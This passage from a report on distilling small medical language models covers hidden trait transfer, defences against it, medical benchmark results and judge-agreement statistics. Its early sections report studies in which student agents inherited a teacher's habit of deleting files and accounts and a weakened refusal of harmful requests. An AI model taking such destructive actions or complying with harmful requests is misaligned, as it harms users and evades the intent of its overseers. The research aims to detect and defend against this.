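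The effect extends to actions as well as opinions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clean". They trained students on the remaining plans, then gave them ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

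A student might act rashly simply because the teacher's plans were short and went straight to one action. To test this, the researchers trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions instead of destructive ones. The second column below comes from tests in which the agent only wrote a plan. The third column comes from tests in which the agent could investigate first and its commands took effect in a simulated system.

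| Agent (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something by the end |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Format accounts for only a small part of the difference. The 35.5% is the average of three training runs that gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, so one run's result is a poor predictor of another's. The students usually obeyed when a prompt explicitly prohibited deletion.

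Dang and colleagues then had another language model audit the filtered plans. It removed one of 1,200, and the students were no safer afterwards. They suggest that the filtering may transmit the trait. The filter had removed 39 to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', and some prompts had no plans left. If the student learns from which tasks are missing, the remaining plans can together transmit the trait even though each one passes inspection. The hospital should therefore record which kinds of patients have most of their drafts removed by the filter, which would also reveal the gaps in rare conditions described earlier.

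In all these studies, the researchers created the trait on purpose and usually made it strong, which limits what the results prove about ordinary projects. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests to varying degrees, then trained students on its answers to harmless ones. When a Llama-2 teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, its student complied with 5%. When the teacher complied with 94%, the student complied with 25%. A Qwen student picked up the trait when it was much weaker in the teacher, so a weak trait isn't always safe to ignore.

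### Blocking known channels

Kim and Choi tested a defence that finds the numbers or words carrying the trait and bans them. They compared a teacher that had a trait with a neutral one, looked for the character that the first teacher overused most at a particular position, banned it there and generated the text again. A teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 too often as the second digit of its numbers. After a ban, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after another ban, it overused 8 as the third digit.

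Kim and Choi repeated this with 16 traits, six text formats and two models, for a total of 192 combinations. An overused character appeared in 131 of them, and banning it exposed a new one in 102. Neutral teachers produced no such chains. In a more extreme test, they banned all digits, which made the task impossible. A teacher with a preference for snails then began to write "Snail", and when they banned the name, it wrote "snai". They compare this to squeezing a balloon, which makes it bulge somewhere else.

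What matters for distillation is how much of the trait still reaches the student. They measured this as the difference between the students of a raven teacher and a snail teacher:

| Change to the number lists | Share of the original difference that remained |
|---|---|
| Same average first digit for both teachers | 104% |
| Ban on 4 overused features | 64% |
| Ban on 14 overused features | 26% |

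The wider ban removed about three-quarters of the transfer, so blocking works better than the balloon comparison suggests. This improvement was not apparent from the text, because the gap between the two teachers' character frequencies was still 81% of its original size. Matching the average first digit removed a visible difference but did not reduce the transfer at all. An auditor therefore can't judge a ban by how much more alike it makes the texts look.

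Kim and Choi also replaced the activity of a small group of the teacher's components with activity from a neutral teacher as the original teacher wrote. This cut the transfer by 46% (95% confidence interval 20 to 72%). They tested it on only one pair of traits, one format and one model.

Both defences need a neutral version of the teacher for comparison. A hospital that had one could use it as the teacher instead. The bans are also hard to apply to discharge advice, because the banned features would be ordinary words that patients need to read.

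### Finding a trait that nobody has named

A hospital usually won't know what trait to look for. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) look for a faint tendency across the whole dataset. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the embeddings of clean models' answers to the same prompt. They then average the differences over the dataset and find the 20 topics closest to this average in a list of several hundred.

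The method was tested on datasets with a hidden bias towards a subject such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Stalin, after a filter had removed every explicit mention of that subject. When a clean version of the teacher was available for comparison, a related topic appeared among the 20 topics for 97% of the biased datasets, with false alarms in 7% of comparisons. The correlation between the method's findings and the true biases was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When other models had to be used for comparison instead, detection fell to 57%, false alarms rose to 11% and the correlation dropped to 0.46.

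The method needs only the prompts, the answers and some comparison models, so it works with commercial teachers. But it often identifies only a broad category, such as religion, and it can't show whether the dataset favours or opposes the topic. Every test dataset consisted entirely of text with a single bias, which would make detection easier than in a mixed dataset. In discharge advice, the method might reveal an unusual emphasis on one drug, but a tendency to play down symptoms may not match any topic on the list.

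Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, search the student's parameters instead. Their method, called STIFLE, has one teacher produce datasets for several different tasks. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same starting model on each dataset and records how its parameters change. Skills should change by different amounts from task to task, while a trait the teacher brings to everything should change by about the same amount each time. The estimated direction of the trait is

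$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes differ between datasets. Suppose four datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 2, 2, 6 and 6 along a skill direction. The average change is mostly skill, with 4 for the skill and 1 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait (1 / 0.01) and 1 for the skill (4 / 4), so the result points almost entirely along the trait direction.

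Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences that had passed through ten tasks, including code and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine students and removed it from the tenth. In the tasks where they could measure performance, they could remove enough of the direction to eliminate the preference without making the student worse at its task. When they greatly strengthened the direction instead, the student began to name the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer can use this method to discover the trait without guessing it first.

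STIFLE needs many varied datasets from one teacher, which a hospital with a single task won't have. Its tests used only one 7-billion-parameter model, as both teacher and student, with rank-8 LoRA and animal preferences. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait. If all the hospital's datasets share a polite tone and medical vocabulary, it might find those instead. It would probably miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, because the trait wouldn't affect every dataset in the same way.

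A method that needs only one trained student would be more practical. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "weight lens" that identified the trait of nearly every student tested, using only the student's parameters. Those traits were mostly simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and a habit that affects medical judgement may be harder to recognise. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests a possible check before training. It found that the gradients of some subliminal data correlate with the internal change that gave the teacher its trait, but an auditor would need to know that change first.

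### Choosing a teacher from another family

A developer can avoid the best-documented form of the effect by choosing a teacher unrelated to the student. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) supports this with an experiment by CTGT, a company that sells AI models for finance. CTGT trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or softens its answers about them.

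They wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question on a sensitive Chinese subject and one on a similar event elsewhere. One pair covers the famines of China's Great Leap Forward and Soviet Ukraine. Judges from four American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Subtracting the second score from the first separates political censorship from general caution. On the 76 most political pairs, the results were:

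| Model | Sensitive questions | Matched questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B after training on the teacher | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student did not become measurably more censored. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result, but it published the questions, evaluation code and models, so others can check it. The teacher's high score shows that the test can detect censorship. The experiment covers only one trait and one pair of unrelated models, so it does not show what happens when the teacher and student come from the same model family. A student trained on its own corrected work did equally well at financial reasoning, so the Chinese teacher was not necessary.

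Other experiments show that using a student from a different model family does not fully prevent traits from transferring. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was a different model, such as GPT, and removed every mention of that name from its outputs. With enough data, a student from Google's Gemma family also identified itself as that model. Animal preferences also transferred between families, but more weakly. In the deletion experiment, Qwen students of a Llama teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.2% before training, although one of the three students became safer.

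Whether a trait can pass between different model families seems to depend on the type of text. Jürß and Liò build on work by Draganov and colleagues, who passed biases between the Gemma and GPT families through short answers to open-ended questions, even after filtering out every mention of the bias's subject. Number lists may carry a pattern that affects only closely related models, but prose can also express a bias through word choice, which any language model can learn.

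An unrelated teacher therefore lowers the risk most when the output is narrow, such as a label, a calculation or a command from a fixed list, and when the unwanted trait has little to do with the task. It offers less protection for discharge advice, because the advice is open-ended prose and the habits a hospital should fear most, such as discouraging patients from seeking help, would affect the advice itself. The hospital should still prefer an unrelated teacher if it is equally good, but it needs to check where both models came from. Companies often fine-tune another company's open model and release it under a new name, so two models with different names can share the same starting parameters.

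### What inspecting the data can certify

Clinicians who read every draft can certify that the drafts contain correct doses and the necessary warnings, but this doesn't let them certify how the student will behave. The mathematics solutions in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues were correct and looked harmless, but the student trained on them recommended murder. The judge's origin also matters, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass through a judge's scores.

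The hospital therefore has to test the student directly and keep a record of which models wrote, filtered and scored its training data. The tests should include open questions outside discharge advice and ambiguous cases where a bad habit could show. They should use the same system prompt as in deployment, and a student trained on the full dataset. Asking the model the same questions before fine-tuning, and comparing the answers, shows which habits are new.

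A few hundred clean answers make a common trait unlikely but can't rule out a rare one, just as they can't rule out rare dangerous errors. The test will also miss any trait that appears only in situations it doesn't cover.

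## Results of distilled models in medicine

Several research teams have distilled small models for medical text and published their scores. The evidence is strongest for narrow tasks, such as finding a laboratory value in a patient's notes, because people can check the answers against the notes. Open-ended advice, such as discharge instructions, is harder to assess, and the best scores for it come from judge models.

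### MedPsy's teacher and training data

In their November 2026 paper on MedPsy, Vitabile and colleagues at Tether AI Research describe a medical distillation project in unusual detail. They compared three candidate teachers on seven sets of exam-style questions and on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that judges grade using criteria from 262 physicians.

Baichuan-M3-235B averaged 74.8% on the exams, against 72.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 72.6% for Fleming-R1-32B. On HealthBench it led by about 6 to 12 points, depending on the other model and the judge. Vitabile and colleagues then trained three 4-billion-parameter student models on answers to the same 170,000 prompts, changing only which model generated the answers.

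| Source of the training answers | Student's exam average | Student's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming-R1-32B | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 63.0 | 71.0 |
| Both, mixed | 63.4 | 60.0 |

Exam results alone would have given no reason to choose Baichuan over the other teacher. Baichuan did better in conversation, but mixing the two teachers' answers lost almost all of that advantage.

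Baichuan then answered 10.2 million questions for the first stage of fine-tuning. Fleming had written 2.1 million of them, and the rest came from an existing synthetic collection on biology and medicine. The second stage used about 139,000 questions from the training sections of three public medical datasets. Generating the data took about 8,000 of the 8,250 GPU hours in the final run, so training used little of the compute.

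The paper reports no check on whether Baichuan's answers were correct, although the public exam questions have answer keys. On test questions from the largest of those datasets, Baichuan was right 76.9% of the time. If it did equally well on the 129,000 training questions, about 30,000 of the answers the student learned from were wrong. Earlier experiments showed that filtering by correctness doesn't reliably raise exam scores, but a hospital would still want to know how many of the wrong answers could hurt someone.

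### What each training stage contributed

After fine-tuning, the students had two stages of reinforcement learning on exam questions. The first used about 16,000 questions that the student could answer at least some of the time. The second used 2,439 questions for the larger student and 4,317 for the smaller one. Two-thirds of these were questions the student had failed in all five attempts, and the rest were ones it could already answer.

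| After this stage | Exam average, 1.7B | Exam average, 4B | HealthBench, 1.7B | HealthBench, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 50.0 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| First fine-tuning | 57.5 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| Second fine-tuning | 59.7 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| First reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 68.9 | 70.3 | 74.0 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 62.6 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 74.0 |

The first fine-tuning stage produced the largest gain on exams and all of the gain on HealthBench. Learning to converse seems to take much less data than learning medical knowledge. The trial student trained on 170,000 of Baichuan's answers scored 71.0 on HealthBench, close to the finished model's 74.0, but its exam average was more than seven points lower.

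The first stage of reinforcement learning barely changed accuracy, but it made answers much shorter. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the larger student's answers shrank from about 2,230 tokens to 760. A penalty for long answers caused part of this reduction and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Vitabile and colleagues also removed or replaced single parts of the process and compared the results on three of the exams:

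- When random questions replaced the selected ones in the last stage, the larger student scored 27.4% instead of 32.4% on MedXpertQA, the hardest exam. The other two exams hardly changed.
- Without any fine-tuning, the first stage of reinforcement learning brought the larger model to an average of only 55.9%, compared with 62.3% for the normal process.
- When reinforcement learning used only questions the student had always failed, the larger student's accuracy peaked after four steps at 61.7% and then fell to 58.1%. The student rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

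The reported scores for each run come from the point in training where it scored best on these same exams. That inflates all the scores a little, so the five-point difference on the hardest exam is better evidence than the differences of about one point.

Compression, or quantization, did little harm until it became extreme. At a file size of about 2 gigabytes, the heavily compressed larger student averaged 68.6% on the exams, against 62.6% for the lightly compressed smaller one. A developer with limited memory may therefore do better to compress a larger student than to choose a smaller one. Results also differed between compression methods. Two versions of the smaller student stored each parameter in about 4 bits, but the one compressed with a calibration step scored 74.0% on the licensing exam and the other 70.4%.

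### MedPsy against a model seven times its size

MedGemma-27B is a medical model from Google with 27 billion parameters. The table gives HealthBench scores from the most lenient and the strictest of the three judges.

| Model | Exam average | HealthBench, lenient judge | HealthBench, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy, 4B | 70.5 | 74.0 | 51.3 |
| MedPsy, 1.7B | 62.6 | 70.3 | 46.0 |
| MedGemma, 27B | 70.0 | 65.0 | 44.7 |
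| MedGemma 1.5, 4B | 51.2 | 54.0 | 31.0 |

The larger MedPsy model and MedGemma-27B did about equally well on exams. MedGemma-27B did better on four of the seven, while MedPsy's biggest lead was on MedXpertQA, where it scored 30.6% against 25.2%. MedPsy also did slightly better on two tasks with questions about clinical documents of 5,000 to 7,000 words, scoring 85.5% and 87.5% against 82.8% and 80.2%. That is encouraging for a hospital whose student model has to read long records. The smaller MedPsy model scored only 59% and 67% on the same tasks.

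The larger MedPsy model's lead on HealthBench grows on the 1,000 hardest conversations, where the lenient judge gave it 58.0 and MedGemma-27B 42.7. A breakdown of those scores shows where the lead comes from:

| Hardest HealthBench conversations | MedPsy, 4B | Same model before medical training | MedGemma, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| Completeness | 64.1 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
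| Context awareness | 50.7 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Instruction following | 53.4 | 58.5 | 54.6 |
| Communication quality | 71.3 | 74.6 | 71.4 |

Medical training raised accuracy by about nine points, but completeness by 20 and context awareness by 25. The student seems to have learned Baichuan's consultation habits more thoroughly than new facts. These habits are useful because a reply that leaves out a warning can harm a patient. The student's lead over MedGemma-27B was 15 points, but its lead in accuracy was about six.

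### What the MedPsy scores leave out

The final results came from the same benchmarks used to select the teacher, but this alone can't explain gains this large, because there were only three teachers to choose from. The more serious problem is that the selection favoured a teacher whose replies the judges rated highly, and the same judges then graded a student trained to write like it. All three judges could share a preference for thorough, well-organised replies, and their agreement on the ranking would not reveal it.

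Vitabile and colleagues found 157 overlaps between the training data and the 14,223 test questions, 125 of them in a single exam. Removing the overlapping questions changed the averages by less than half a point. Their search matched strings of text, so it could have missed reworded questions.

The paper reports no clinician's rating of any MedPsy answer. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but models graded the replies against them. How well such grading matches physicians' own is a separate question. The paper also doesn't count harmful errors. A HealthBench score adds up weighted criteria, so a reply can lose points for a dangerous statement and still score well overall. On emergency referrals, the larger model scored 81.7 across all conversations and 62.3 on the hardest ones under the lenient judge. Neither number measures how many people with an emergency the model would have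 told to stay at home.

Exam questions are even further from patient care. They supply the relevant facts and a short list of answers that includes the right one, whereas a patient may not mention a relevant medicine. Vitabile and colleagues say the models should not diagnose or treat patients on their own, and call for safety benchmarks and tests of medical error detection. MedPsy shows that a 4-billion-parameter student can match a much larger model on exams, but it does not show how often the student would endanger a patient.

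### Extracting facts from clinical notes

Narrower tasks, such as answering questions about patients' notes, allow better tests. In *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) trained student models to answer such questions, including whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. The teacher, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, used 10,000 discharge summaries to generate about 634,000 questions, each with an answer, the passage that supported it and a short explanation. A third of the questions were deliberately unanswerable from the note.

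The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter student against three reference standards. One was a set of 1,000 questions that the teacher had written and people had corrected. Another was a set of 2,300 answers that people prepared from scratch to 23 questions about each of 100 notes. Those questions followed the entry criteria for a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The table gives plain accuracy for the first set and balanced accuracy for the second, which gives the "yes" and "no" groups equal weight regardless of their size.

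| Reference standard | 8B model before training | 8B student | 70B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's questions, corrected by people | 68.4% | 89.1% | 76.1% |
| Apixaban criteria, answered by people | 84.0% | 93.5% | 88.7% |

The third standard was a public set of 288 patient records from a 2018 competition, which people had labelled for 13 trial criteria. The teacher did best on these records, and the student scored between the teacher and the untrained model. The student's lead was thus largest on questions its own teacher had written, and Woo and colleagues warn that models score well much more easily on such questions than on ones people write.

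On unanswerable yes/no questions, the student was right 88.0% of the time and the teacher 69.5%. On answerable ones, the student was slightly worse, at 84.7% against 88.6%. A student can beat its teacher on unanswerable questions because the teacher was prompted to write them for the training data, so their correct label was known in advance. During the test, the teacher had to detect that the note lacked the answer.

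Another student, trained without any unanswerable questions, got every unanswerable yes/no question wrong, although the model had got 27.7% of them right before training. This matters for hospitals because a student trained without examples where "not in the note" is the correct answer may invent a value instead.

The averages also hide a worryingly low score on bleeding, which apixaban makes more likely. A version of the student trained only on the 100,000 questions the teacher had rated hardest had the best average on the apixaban criteria, 94.2%. But it scored only 80.0% on the bleeding question, compared with 89.4% for the full student and 92.1% for the teacher. With 100 notes per question, these differences come from few patients, but they are a good reason to set a separate minimum score for each criterion where mistakes are dangerous.

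The teacher's errors followed patterns that a developer could look for. It sometimes reduced a range such as 60–70% to one of its ends, and it once mistook the digits in a privacy marker for a test result. It also applied the standard for men to a woman's haemoglobin and labelled it low. Woo and colleagues see the students as a way to narrow a large group of patients before people review those who remain, which limits the damage from a wrong answer.

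### Removing patients' identities

Before researchers can use clinical notes, someone has to remove names, dates, addresses and other identifying details. Posada, Datta and Desai (*TIDE 2.0*) released software for this in October 2026, including a distilled student. The teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the identifiers in about 13,000 notes from Stanford Medicine. The student, a language model called DeBERTa, labels each token, for example as "patient" or "date", and doesn't write text.

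The student runs inside the hospital, but to train it, Stanford had to send the 13,000 notes, with their identifiers, to a cloud service under a data protection contract. A hospital that distills a model for privacy should check whether its own contracts allow this, or use an open-weight teacher on its own servers.

The reference standard was 1,381 other Stanford notes in which annotators had marked 10,229 identifiers. The main measure was recall, the share of these identifiers for which the model gave the right type and marked nearly the same stretch of text as the annotators. Averaged over nine types with equal weight, recall was 0.90 for the teacher and 0.81 for the student. The student did worse on every type, and both models did worst on locations, where recall was 0.66 for the teacher and 0.55 for the student.

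Posada and colleagues did not measure the errors in the student's training labels. The teacher's recall suggests that they missed roughly one identifier in ten, and each omission trained the student to treat an identifier as ordinary text.

The student also did worse at another institution. When all identifiers count equally, its recall was 0.88 at Stanford and 0.77 on 1,304 notes from elsewhere. Recall fell from 0.79 to 0.39 for hospital names and from 0.85 to 0.56 for phone numbers. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar local names and number formats caused the drop, but they did not examine the missed cases. The outside notes were also labelled under different rules and had realistic substitutes for the original identifiers, which may explain some of the drop.

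At a recall of 0.77, the software would miss nearly five of the about 21 identifiers in a typical note from the second set. Many of the misses were partial matches or identifiers labeled with the wrong type. The software covered 99% of the characters in identifying text at Stanford and 95% at the other institution. These figures are much more reassuring, but a single uncovered name can be enough to identify a patient.

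### Small models without task training in a Swiss hospital

In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), researchers at Lausanne University Hospital tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French patient data. The study did not involve distillation. The researchers gave the models instructions without examples and did not fine-tune them for any task.

Several results in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of real items a model found with the share of its reported items that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

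| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find two planted sentences and combine them | 500 discharge letters | Best F1 0.998 |
| Translate letters into English | 20 letters | Clinicians satisfied with three of six models |
| Find patient identifiers | 3,687 documents | Best F1 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 letters | Best F1 0.35 |
| Rewrite discharge letters for patients | 14 letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability and tone |
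| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfactory on any criterion |

In the first task, the letters contained the sentences "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", placed far apart, and the model had to give the dinosaur's colour. This tests whether a model can find and connect facts, but a sentence about a dinosaur stands out in a medical letter far more than a changed dose does.

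The fifth task closely resembles the running example of discharge advice. Two clinicians rated the rewritten letters from "neutral" to "satisfied" on accuracy of diagnosis and on safety. They rated the treatment plans and the instructions for patients, which are the parts a patient acts on, below "neutral". Their agreement about safety was poor, and for several models it was no better than chance, so the acceptable safety ratings are weak evidence that the letters were safe.

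The study scored the summaries written for other doctors only by the words they shared with a reference text, without ratings from clinicians. The best score was 0.169 out of 1. A good summary in different words would also score low, so the scores are weak evidence of the summaries' quality.

Medical fine-tuning by an outside developer did not always improve results. One of the six models, Meditron3-Phi4, is a medical version of another, Phi4. Clinicians found invented information in 11 of its 20 translations, compared with two of Phi4's. The researchers think Meditron3-Phi4's training had limited it to short outputs.

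The samples were small. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study is good evidence that a hospital can't install a small general model and expect usable discharge advice, but it doesn't show that a student distilled for that purpose would fail.

### Why some tasks worked and others did not

Small models did best when the input contained everything the answer needed, as in extracting a laboratory value from a note or translating a letter. To identify a side effect of immunotherapy, a model has to decide whether the drug caused the patient's symptoms, which the letter may not state explicitly. Writing discharge advice can require even more, such as knowing which symptoms mean the patient should return to hospital.

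The same difference appears within a single task. Woo and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was in a certain range. When they asked the 8-billion-parameter student directly, its balanced accuracy was 74.3%. When they asked it only for the highest recorded value and had software check the range, balanced accuracy rose to 89.6%. The same change raised the teacher's balanced accuracy from 77.4% to 94.9%.

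Training on the exact task also mattered. Finding identifiers requires no medical judgement, yet the best model in Lausanne that was not trained for the task had an F1 score of only 0.34. A smaller type of model that the hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 human-labelled documents scored 0.94. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* doesn't make clear whether those documents overlapped with the test set, so the true gap could be smaller, but the gap is so large that training probably explains most of it. TIDE 2.0's student learned a similar task from a teacher's labels rather than human labels, and did well at the institution where it was trained.

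It is harder to say how much distillation helps with open-ended advice. MedPsy improved greatly after distillation, but judge models graded its answers. The models in the Lausanne study were graded by clinicians but had no training for the task. None of these studies had clinicians compare a small model's advice before and after distillation, so the hospital would have to run that comparison itself.

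In the meantime, the hospital could have the student extract each drug, dose and appointment from the record, answering "not in the note" when one is missing, and pass the doses to the software check described earlier. Clinicians would then review the student's written explanation, which is the part with the weakest evidence behind it. A second hospital would need to repeat the tests on its own records before using the same student.

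## Measuring agreement between a judge model and human raters

Researchers assess how far to trust a judge model's scores by having people and the judge label the same items, called a calibration set, and measuring how often the labels agree. There are several formulas for measuring agreement, and they can produce very different estimates of the same judge's reliability.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

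Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with matching labels}}{\text{all items}}$$

It works for any set of categories. But two raters who label at random will sometimes agree too, and they will agree often if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

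Here $a_k$ is the share of items the human labels $k$, and $b_k$ is the share the judge labels $k$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement below chance. It suits two raters and unordered categories.

Of the hospital's 10,000 drafts of discharge advice, 92% are acceptable and the judge passes 89.4%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the drafts, it would still agree with the clinicians on 0.92 × 0.894 + 0.08 × 0.106 = 83.1% of them. It actually agrees on 93.4%, so kappa is (0.934 − 0.831) / (1 − 0.831) = 0.61.

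Researchers often interpret kappa with a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. The judge here falls in that band even though it misses one dangerous draft in four. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

A judge that passes every draft without reading it agrees with the clinicians 92% of the time. Its chance agreement is also 92% (0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0), so its kappa is zero. Kappa therefore shows that this judge is useless, even though its percent agreement is almost as high as the real judge's.

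Percent agreement and kappa can differ just as much in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a general chatbot benchmark, and found that percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The judge with the best kappa agreed with the reference labels 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51.

### How kappa depends on the share of dangerous drafts

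Suppose the judge always passes 95% of acceptable drafts and rejects 75% of dangerous ones, while the share of dangerous drafts varies:

| Dangerous drafts | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 93.4% | 0.21 |
| 8% | 93.4% | 83.1% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 91.0% | 68.6% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 85.0% | 50.0% | 0.70 |

The judge's accuracy on each kind of draft is the same in every row, yet kappa more than triples between the first row and the third. When only 1% of 10,000 drafts are dangerous, the judge correctly rejects 75 dangerous drafts but also rejects 495 acceptable ones, so most of its rejections are false alarms. This makes kappa low, even though the judge is no worse at spotting dangerous drafts.

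A hospital therefore can't compare kappas from test sets with different shares of dangerous drafts. A judge that scored 0.70 on a balanced test set could score 0.21 on the output of a good student model. Other statistics have a similar weakness, including KR-20, which measures how consistently the yes/no items in a test go together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a reader might take a KR-20 of 0.52 as the judge's reliability, even though a scorer that made no errors would get the same value.

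### Gwet's AC1

Statisticians call it the kappa paradox when two raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is low because one label is rare. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the statistician Kilem Gwet blamed the way kappa estimates chance agreement and proposed another estimate:

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e'}{1 - p_e'}, \qquad p_e' = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

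$K$ is the number of labels and $\pi_k$ is the average share of items that the raters give label $k$. This estimate never exceeds 0.5 and falls as one label becomes more common. AC1 suits unordered categories where one label is very common, and works with two or more raters. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered grades.

AC1 avoids the paradox, but it can hide exactly the failure a hospital cares about. Suppose the hospital also considers a stricter judge, which misses only 40 dangerous drafts but rejects 776 acceptable ones:

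| Judge | Dangerous drafts missed | Acceptable drafts rejected | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 200 | 460 | 93.4% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Stricter judge | 40 | 776 | 91.8% | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Passes everything | 800 | 0 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.91 |

The stricter judge has the lowest AC1 of the three, below a judge that catches no dangerous drafts. Kappa doesn't distinguish the stricter judge from the original because, like AC1, it treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. The stricter judge would keep 160 more dangerous drafts out of the training set but raise 316 more false alarms. Only the separate error rates show this, so the hospital should always report sensitivity and specificity next to any agreement coefficient.

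The same thing happened in a real hospital. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges with several prompts on German clinical texts. One task was to find serious errors in letters explaining treatment recommendations to cancer patients. The best combination of model and prompt caught 90% of the errors that oncologists had marked, but its many false alarms gave it the lowest AC1, 0.52. A combination that caught only 13% had a higher AC1.

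Pakull and colleagues chose Gwet's coefficients because some labels in their data were rare, and they interpreted the results on the Landis and Koch scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using that scale for Gwet's AC1, since AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

Another alternative is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which equals $2p_o - 1$ for two labels. It is percent agreement rescaled, and it gives 0.87 for the original judge and 0.84 for the one that passes everything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. That is reasonable for showing that human annotators agree with each other overall, but none of the three would reveal a judge that never detects the rare label.

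### Ordered grades and several raters

A rubric might grade drafts as 1 (acceptable), 2 (minor fault) or 3 (dangerous). Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so calling a dangerous draft acceptable counts no more than calling it a minor fault. Weighted kappa lets larger disagreements count more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of drafts that the human grades $i$ and the judge grades $j$. $E_{ij} = a_i b_j$ is the share expected by chance. The weights are often $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, so a two-grade error counts four times as much as a one-grade error. These weights are the same whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. A hospital could give a higher weight to errors where the judge misses a danger, but it should choose the weights before it sees any results.

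Kappa compares two raters at a time, while many studies have ten clinicians who each read only some of the drafts. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole set regardless of item. Disagreement between two categorical ratings is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, while for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. In the discharge example, alpha is 0.61, like kappa, and is just as sensitive to the share of dangerous drafts.

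### Why correlation ignores a lenient judge

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put items in the same order. If there are no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

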